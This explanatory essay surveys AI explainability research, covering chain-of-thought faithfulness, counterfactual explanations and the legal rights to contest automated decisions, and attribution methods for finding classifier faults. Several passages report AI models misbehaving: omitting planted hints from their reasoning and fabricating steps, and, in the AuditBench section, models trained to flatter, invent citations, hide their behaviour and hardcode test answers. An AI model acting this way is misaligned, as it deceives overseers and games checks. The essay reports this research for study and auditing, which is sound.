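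Information about a model's reliability can also help people judge when to doubt its answer, even if it doesn't explain how the model reached that answer. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people classified 78.0 per cent of cases correctly without help and 79.0 per cent with only the AI's decision, which was not a significant improvement. They reached 82.5 per cent when the AI also gave its confidence and 81.5 per cent when it described its own strengths and weaknesses, both significantly better than working alone.

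When people see the model also matters. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people for their own estimates before showing them the model. People with the visible model were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments. However, making people think before they see the advice takes time, and *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* warns that such designs make a system less pleasant to use.

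Clinical results remain mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct advice from incorrect, and that explanations sometimes helped and sometimes worsened over-reliance.

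### Reasons written by language models

Language models can explain their answers in prose, which is easier to read than a heat map or a long list of rules. Many also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. But a model can produce a fluent explanation that leaves out what determined its answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a test in which researchers added a hint to the question that suggested an answer. The models usually gave that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a calculation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate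 value to fit.

These tests use planted hints and, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, may exaggerate the problem. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model can't solve the task without it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations without planting anything. They gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and a reason. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question in which one or two details were different, first without seeing the reason and then with it. The team measured how much of the possible improvement the reasons provided:

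normalised gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the percentage by which the reasons reduce the error rate. If the predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the reasons and 79 per cent with them, the error rate would fall from 30 to 21 per cent, a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own reasons helped more than reasons written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the reasons contain some information about how the model decides.

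But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The experiment measured whether reasons help people predict what a model will do, not whether they help people spot its mistakes. For some tasks, a person can check the written reasoning without knowing whether the model used it. If a model calculates the perimeter of a triangle step by step, anyone can verify the arithmetic. A loan refusal is harder to check, because an officer might confirm that the applicant missed a payment and accept the refusal even though the model based it on something else.

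## What does a person need in order to contest a decision?

A loan officer can overrule a model before a decision goes out, but the applicant usually hears of the decision afterwards and has to rely on what the lender tells her. She may want to know why she was refused, to dispute an error, or to learn what would change the outcome next time. Someone refused a job or a welfare benefit has the same three needs, and an explanation that meets one may not help with the others.

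To understand why she was refused a loan, an applicant needs an account of the facts and criteria that led to the refusal. The information she needs to dispute an error depends on the error. If the lender recorded a payment as missed when it arrived on time, she has to see the recorded data. If she suspects the criteria discriminate against women, her own file won't be enough, because she has to show how the lender treats other people. To get a loan next time, she needs to know which changes would be sufficient and whether she can make any of them.

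### The nearest input with a different output

Counterfactual explanations mainly serve the last of these needs. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the applicant's data, and *d(x, x′)* a measure of the distance between her data and some other input *x′*. The counterfactual is the nearest *x′* that receives a different output:

minimise *d(x, x′)* subject to *f(x′)* ≠ *f(x)*

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) notes that, in practice, programs may accept an input that is only close enough.

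Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 4 on this formula:

score = 2 × (annual income in tens of thousands of dollars) − 3 × (missed payments)

An applicant with an income of $30,000 and one missed payment scores 6 − 3 = 3, so the lender refuses her. With an income of $35,000 she would score 7 − 3 = 4 and get the loan. With no missed payments she would score 6 and also get it.

Both counterfactuals are faithful to the model, but only the one about income is useful as advice. She may be able to earn another $5,000, but she can't go back and make the payment on time. If the lender's record is wrong, however, she needs the counterfactual about the missed payment, because it shows that correcting the record would reverse the decision.

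Which of the two changes is nearer depends on the units. If $10,000 of income and one missed payment each count as one unit of distance, the $5,000 change in income is half a unit and the change in missed payments is one, so the income change is nearer. If $1,000 counts as one unit, the income change is five units and the change in missed payments is nearer. The lender's formula doesn't determine which units are right. A programmer can exclude impossible changes, but the program still won't have information about whether this applicant can find better-paid work.

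The advice is also reliable only for the model that produced it. Bordt and colleagues used one kind of model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit Dataset, which has 20 features covering credit history and personal characteristics. Fewer than half worked on another kind of model that had made the same decision about that person. A lender that changed models between two applications could therefore refuse someone who had followed its advice exactly, though retraining the same kind of model might invalidate less of the advice.

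### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contains two of the relevant rights, and the EU's AI Act adds another. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons in an adverse action notice. None of these laws requires a lender to hand over its model.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
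|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", plus the significance and expected consequences |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The same, when the basis is a contract or the person's explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to give her point of view, and a chance to contest the decision |
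| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The role of the system and the "main elements" of the decision |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, with or without a model | The specific principal reasons |

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation" appears only in a recital, which is part of the preamble and is not binding in the way the articles are. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that there was no general right, and that the EU's highest court would have to settle what the GDPR required.

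The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman (CK in the judgment) a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet didn't refuse the contract itself, but the Court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

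Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the company added nothing to it, and CK had to sue again to enforce the ruling. An expert appointed by the second court recommended that she receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

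The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The Austrian court could, however, decide that it was enough for the company to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactuals, but the Court left the decision to the national judges.

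The word "actually" rules out an explanation in which a lender cites grounds its model never used, which the draft ISO/IEC specification would allow. If the Austrian court confirmed the contradiction in CK's case, the company would also have to explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal.

The Court treated checking the data as a separate right, which comes from the opening words of Article 15(1). According to the judgment, the main purpose of explaining the logic is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. Neither article provides a right to advice on how to succeed next time, so the law doesn't specifically guarantee applicants a usable counterfactual.

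Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A bank that wants to keep its approval threshold secret therefore can't decide on its own to withhold everything from the applicant.

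### A new right with an uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act is broader than the GDPR in one respect. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The systems covered include those used in employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. But the article requires little detail about the model. An employer might satisfy it by explaining that software ranked the candidates, that a manager interviewed only the top ten, and that the ranking depended mostly on experience.

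It's harder to say when people can use this right. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, doesn't postpone Article 86. On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2026. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk. These classification rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers.

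Another amended provision further weakens the right. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules take effect, the Act will generally apply to the organisations operating it only if they significantly change its design afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. Someone refused a loan or a benefit in December 2026 would probably do better to rely on the GDPR where it applies. The AI Act's right applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this will limit its practical effect.

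The American rule is more modest and easier to apply. A lender that rejects an applicant must name the main factors in its decision, and the official interpretation suggests that four are generally enough. A typical reason is that the balances on her credit cards are too high compared with their limits. The lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

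If the applicant who scored 3 received a notice listing her income and a missed payment, she would know the grounds for the decision and could notice if the lender had the wrong payment record. But she wouldn't know that an income of $35,000 was enough, and she might wait until she earned $50,000 before applying again.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, and adversarial ones, where the two sides have opposing interests. Engineers debugging their own model have no reason to mislead themselves, and a company building a tool to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it. But a bank that refuses an applicant has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the applicant may use it to contest the decision.

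Several explanations may fit the same decision, so the bank could choose among them without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no single true reason for a complicated black box's output. They identify four choices that influence the explanation: the method, its settings, the exact model and, for some methods, the group of people used for comparison.

Researchers ran four attribution methods on one person's result from one model trained on the Adult Income data. SHAP gave a large score to the first of the 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest to the ninth. Counterfactuals don't remove the ambiguity, because the researchers found more than 100 of them for each person in the German Credit Dataset.

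The choice of model can change the explanation even when it hardly changes the predictions. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP could give different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. In another test, one classifier identified breast cancer with 96 per cent accuracy and another was trained on randomly assigned labels. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart.

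The effect of the comparison group is easy to calculate for the lender's formula. When a score is a simple sum like this one, SHAP can measure each factor's contribution as its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The lender could compare the applicant, who has $30,000 and one missed payment, with either of these groups:

| Comparison group's averages | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
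|---|---|---|
| $30,000 and no missed payments | 2 × (3 − 3) = 0 | −3 × (1 − 0) = −3 |
| $50,000 and one missed payment | 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 | −3 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

She lost points only for the missed payment when compared with the first group, and only for her income when compared with the second. Both calculations are correct, and a lender worried that she might dispute its payment records could give her the one about income.

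Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods disagree because they measure different things, but they see this as the problem, since nobody has established which of those things the lender must report. Their experiments used public datasets, not companies' letters to customers, so they show that a lender could choose the method that suits it but don't show that lenders do so.

The usual reasons for trusting an expert's explanation may not apply when a person contests a decision. People learn to trust an expert whose explanations have proved right over time, and an expert who expects to be asked again has a reason to be honest. Bordt and colleagues point out that someone who asks a lender to explain a refusal may never deal with that lender again.

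### The legal critique and possible replies

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the law shouldn't require post hoc explanations of automated decisions. They agree that people should be able to understand these decisions, but object that post hoc explanations are neither unique nor sincere. An applicant can't plan around one explanation when others fit equally well. She also can't use it to blame or excuse anybody if it doesn't give the reasons behind the decision. They call the algorithms "insincere-by-design" because a separate program constructs the reasons after the decision has been made.

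Babic and Cohen cite a 1943 US ruling, *SEC v. Chenery*, under which a court may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. If an agency denied someone a benefit based on a black-box model's output, then used another program to produce a plausible reason, it would be hard for the agency to show that it had met this standard. Babic and Cohen would rather use interpretable models and openly accept any loss of accuracy, though Rudin would dispute that interpretable models are usually less accurate on data of this kind.

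One reply is that the charge of insincerity applies more to some explanations than to others. Unlike a simplified copy of the model, a counterfactual is only a statement that a particular change would reverse the decision, and anyone with access to the model can test it. Bordt and colleagues cite a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell that counterfactuals could help people understand, contest and alter decisions without examining the model's internal workings. But a lender that chooses among 100 true counterfactuals can leave out the one that would help the applicant most.

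A regulator could limit that choice by requiring lenders to disclose every change to a single fact that would reverse the decision. The applicant who scored 3 would then learn about both her income and the missed payment. With some models, though, the lender would have nothing to disclose, because no single change would reverse the decision. On the breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found many single-feature counterfactuals for a linear model but none for a random forest that was about as accurate.

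Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test its decisions directly. She could, for instance, submit applications of her own choosing and compare the approval rates for men and women. The Court of Justice envisaged an outsider checking the explanations where trade secrets are involved, but Bordt and colleagues think that even access to the source code and training data wouldn't tell her which explanation was correct, because no correct one exists.

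This is good advice for an examiner looking for discrimination, but the people refused still need explanations. CK could not run Dun & Bradstreet's model, and a test of average approval rates would not have told her why she couldn't have a €10 phone contract. She also needed some account of the decision to judge whether it was worth contesting. Even a bad explanation was useful to her, because it described her credit as very good, which gave the court a contradiction to investigate.

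## Can explanations reveal a classifier's faults?

Engineers who debug their own model have no reason to pick a misleading explanation, so post hoc methods should work better here than in a dispute between a lender and an applicant. Companies also use these methods mostly for debugging. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, the study behind Newman's account of industry practice. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form.

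The engineers checked whether the features that mattered most to the model made sense. Organisations generally used domain experts' judgement as the standard, so they treated a mismatch between the explanation and an expert's expectations as a possible fault. The interviewees found these checks useful, but the interviews didn't measure how many faults the checks uncovered or missed. A mismatch can also mean that the explanation is wrong and the model is fine.

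### How LIME and Shapley values score features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies with random patches greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy.
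3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. The weights of this model are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

*L(f, g, πₓ)* + *Ω(g)*, where *L* = Σ *πₓ(z)* × (*f(z)* − *g(z′)*)²

Here *f(z)* is the classifier's output for an altered copy *z*, and *z′* is the list of patches visible in that copy. The weight *πₓ(z)* shrinks as the copy gets less like the original *x*. *Ω(g)* is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the explanation to a fixed number of patches or, for text, words.

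Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on them. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of lung disease from a radiograph that shows a lesion and carries a hospital's tag. The output is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.8 with only the tag, 0.4 with only the lesion, and 0.9 with both.

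| Order | Change from the tag | Change from the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Tag first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Lesion first | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The two averages add up to 0.7, which is exactly the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. For *M* features, the general formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ [*|S|*! (*M* − *|S|* − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f(S ∪ {i})* − *f(S)*]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's output when it has only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values. One method is a LIME-style regression with specially chosen weights.

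Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. In practice, the same output can still have different explanations, because somebody has to decide what the model's output would be "without" a feature. The lender made that decision by choosing a comparison group, which is why its choice changed the applicant's scores.

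An engineer who saw 0.55 attributed to the tag would know that something was wrong. But if she examined a radiograph with the same lesion and no tag, the output would be 0.4, and the explanation would attribute the whole rise of 0.2 to the lesion. Although correct, this explanation would make the faulty classifier look sound.

### Snow, source tags and padding

The best-known demonstration of LIME used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately made faulty. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever the bottom of the picture contained snow or a light background.

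They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier had got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME had highlighted the patches behind each prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

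That is a large change, though the task was easy. Almost half the students had guessed the answer from the photographs alone, and the snow was in plain view. Nobody saw explanations of a classifier that was working properly, so the experiment can't show how often LIME would make people suspect one.

Other researchers found faults that nobody had planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, discovered the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.) They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels to produce a heat map. For some horse pictures, the map was brightest in the lower left corner, over the tag. Tags like this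 appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset, a standard benchmark of 9,963 images, and nobody had noticed them. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's confidence in "horse" became much lower. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

Checking heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program called SpRAy that groups similar heat maps. For the horse pictures it found four groups: one focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. SpRAy then revealed a fault in a second model, a neural network that had not relied on the horse tag. This network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding that engineers had added to make the pictures square, because for aeroplanes the padding was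 usually plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories by hand.

### An experiment with planted faults

These successes don't show how often explanations fail, because researchers rarely publish cases where an explanation missed a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting spurious signals. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

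They worked with hand radiographs labelled by bone age, knee radiographs labelled by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset they added a signal (a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one category. For example, they might paste a tag onto every hand radiograph from a child who had not reached puberty.

To check whether a model had learned to depend on the signal, the researchers added the signal to images the model had placed in other categories and counted how many moved to the signal's category. They called the model spurious if more than 85 per cent moved, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent moved for every signal and category.

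They compared heat maps from the two kinds of model using three measures:

- **Known spurious signal detection:** They gave the spurious model an image with the signal and compared its heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** They gave both models an image without the signal and compared the two heat maps. A high score is bad, because the spurious model's explanation then looks normal.
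- **False alarm:** They gave both models an image with the signal and compared the two heat maps. A high score is bad, because the normal model's explanation then looks like a faulty model's.

The scores measure visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, the researchers count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ranges below cover the four attribution methods they tested on the bone-age radiographs.

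| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, and did similarly well with stripes. They didn't highlight the blur, even in images that contained it. Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated this kind of failure in 2016, noting that LIME couldn't explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no single patch is responsible for the tint.

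The heat maps often gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even for normal models, which didn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the simplest method's heat maps matched the ideal tag map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious model (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from that which model she had.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods they were below 0.4 on the bone-age images, so the two models' heat maps looked different even without the tag. That wouldn't help the engineer much, because she has no second model to compare hers with. A difference between two heat maps also doesn't show that a hospital tag was the cause.

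Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a category's score is to a concept the user defines with example images. When they supplied images of the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the model's dependence on them and was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or particular finger joints, the scores did not reveal that the model was using something else.

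The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the engineer chose a test image with the tag, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too. A common quality check for this method is the share of top-ranked images in the same category as the test image. But that share could rise when the model was faulty, because a model that sorts images by tag groups them neatly.

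### What people concluded from the explanations

The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
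|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The only group to reject the faulty model had been warned about the signal and shown concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who didn't know about the signal, which is fair if "effective" means keeping a faulty model out of use. But the explanations did have some effect, since unwarned people who saw them rated the faulty model 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only predictions.

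The study has some weaknesses as a test of professionals. Of the 200 participants, 99 had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and only 51 were researchers or practitioners. The experiments with heat maps also did not include LIME and SHAP, the methods that many engineers use.

Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, tested SHAP and LIME, though on a much smaller scale. He gave 21 people, two-thirds of them computer science students, a model that predicted house prices in California. In one version, he changed the income figures for a quarter of the more expensive homes and swapped the labels for longitude and number of households. As a result, latitude seemed to matter a great deal and longitude hardly at all, which makes little sense for a location. Two people found a fault in the model using SHAP, and one found a fault using LIME. On average, the participants felt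 they understood the model and were confident in it.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

With all these methods, the engineer has to supply part of the answer. To see a tag in a heat map, she has to look at an image that has the tag and ask about the category it predicts. To use TCAV, she has to think of the tag and collect examples of it. To use influential training images, she has to start from a test image with the tag and notice what the influential images have in common. Each of these steps is easy if she already suspects the tag, but otherwise she needs luck to find it.

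An engineer's chance of finding the signal depends on how common it is. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag and she looks at 20 at random, she has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one tag. If only one picture in 100 has it, her chance is about 18 per cent. She then has to realise that the highlighted area is a problem, which is easy for a tag and harder for a shadow or a background texture.

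This explains most of the apparent conflict between the successes and the failures. The snow and the source tag were visible, confined to one part of the picture and common in the images that people examined. The aeroplane padding shows that explanations can also reveal faults that nobody suspected, but a program had first compared the heat maps for a whole dataset, and the researchers still had to work out what the unusual group meant. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the signal.

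Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Attribution methods can disagree about the same input, so an engineer also has to choose between them. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares methods by gradually training a model to respond to a planted pattern and checking whether the explanations focus more on the pattern as the response grows stronger. In one example, the correlation between the two was 0.98 for a simple saliency map and 0.61 for LIME. Methods that did well on such tests were better at exposing spurious correlations in later debugging. But the tester knows where the planted pattern is, so a good result doesn't guarantee that the method would lead anyone to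 a signal they hadn't thought of.

### Changing the data instead

An engineer can also look for faults without any explanation, by changing the inputs and watching the outputs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) suggests replacing a picture's background, deleting the main object, or combining objects with backgrounds from other categories. If a classifier still labels a picture "car" when only the motorway is left, it is relying on the motorway.

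Both the researchers who promoted explanations and those who criticised them relied on tests like this. Lapuschkin and colleagues got the idea from a heat map, then confirmed it by pasting the tag onto the Ferrari. Adebayo and colleagues decided which of their models were faulty by adding the signal and counting the changed predictions. This kind of test is better than a heat map for confirming a suspected fault, because it shows directly whether the signal changes the output, whereas a heat map can highlight the tag even when the model is normal.

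Unlike changing one feature at a time, testing on data from a new source doesn't require the engineer to think of the feature. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94 per cent of held-out posts right. On web pages about the same subjects it got only 57.3 per cent right, little better than guessing. This showed that the classifier was faulty, but not why. LIME revealed the reason by highlighting words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

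The explanations had some value even without the new data. Members of the public who saw explanations of a few predictions were good at recognising that a classifier trained on cleaned data was better than this one, even though the better one scored lower on held-out posts (88.6 per cent). That is useful when new data are expensive or don't exist yet.

Engineers can also measure accuracy separately for subgroups. Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 radiographs, half from patients with a disease. A tag appears on the radiographs of 490 of the 500 diseased patients and only ten of the 500 healthy ones. A classifier that uses only the tag will be right 980 times, an accuracy of 98 per cent. It will be wrong about all ten diseased patients without a tag and all ten healthy patients with one.

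Splitting the results by tag would expose this, but somebody has to label the radiographs by tag first, which again requires suspecting the tag. Small subgroups also give imprecise results. If a different classifier were right about seven of the ten diseased patients without a tag, its true accuracy for such patients could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. When Delzer and Bender kept both the data and the exceptions scarce, as they often are in medicine, the validation data contained too few exceptions to choose reliably between models.

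### Searches by automated agents

Thinking of the right hypothesis is the hard part, so some researchers have given that job to AI agents. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an agent that investigates image models. It guesses what a model might rely on, then tests the guess by generating or editing pictures and checking the model's scores. When it reaches a conclusion, it generates new pictures with and without the suspected feature, and starts again if the scores don't differ as expected.

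The team tried the agent on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that responded more strongly to birds on a beach. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour modestly better than those of earlier automated methods. When the dependency was strong, a language model that compared the descriptions with the truth chose the agent's about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

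The agent also tended to stop too soon. When a model needed two features together, the agent found both in 80 per cent of cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only 20 per cent, probably because it stopped after finding one. An engineer who removed only the reported feature would still have a faulty model. These percentages are rough because there were only five models of each kind.

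The agent found dependencies in widely used models that nobody had reported before. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised teachers partly by their classrooms. YOLOv8, tested as a detector for self-driving cars, gave pedestrians higher scores when there was a crosswalk in the picture, so it may be less reliable for someone crossing elsewhere. The agent explains its findings in plain English, but it bases them on tests of the model's behaviour and does not examine the model's internal workings.

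The benchmark *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly on language models. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, and to avoid admitting it. An agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

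With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tools had another language model write many varied prompts. One of these tools gave the model under investigation raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models easiest to investigate. On models with stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly less successful. On the hardest group, no tool improved the result by more than 2.1 percentage points.

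These figures may understate what such tools can do. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training.

In one case, looking inside the model clearly helped. Some models gave sceptical answers about AI regulation, but only when they discussed specific laws. On one such model, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret, the agent found features related to regulation, asked about them, and succeeded in eight runs. But it did better still with two of the tools that generated prompts, succeeding in 15 runs with each.

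In another case, the agent had the evidence but couldn't use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which were closely related to the cheating. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the model's solutions worked on inputs other than the test cases.

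## Does explaining a classifier help anyone correct it?

An engineer who finds that her classifier relies on a hospital tag still has to stop it from doing so. How much control an explanation gives her depends on what she can change: the training data, the training objective, features inside the model, or the rules that turn its output into a decision. It also depends on whether she has the authority to make the change and what else the change would affect.

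Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that most explanation methods don't specify which part of the system someone could modify in response, who may do so, or under what constraints. A saliency map, for example, gives information about a model but has no "well-defined object of control". A developer may be able to retrain the model, while a doctor may want to impose a safety rule but have no authority to retrain anything. They also describe a gap between what people ask for, such as a language model that never produces unsafe text, and the mechanical changes that would achieve it.

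The complaint is fair for feature attribution, but less so for a few methods whose explanations consist of parts that a person can change.

### Editing a rule

The expert who used TEIRESIAS corrected MYCIN by adding a rule. Someone with a short rule list learned from data can also correct it by adding a rule, and can calculate the effects beforehand. In the earlier hospital example, 490 of 500 diseased patients and ten of 500 healthy ones have a tag on their radiographs. Suppose a lesion is visible in 80 per cent of the diseased patients and 10 per cent of the healthy ones, with or without a tag.

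| On the radiograph | Diseased patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and lesion | 392 | 1 |
| Tag only | 98 | 9 |
| Lesion only | 8 | 49 |
| Neither | 2 | 441 |

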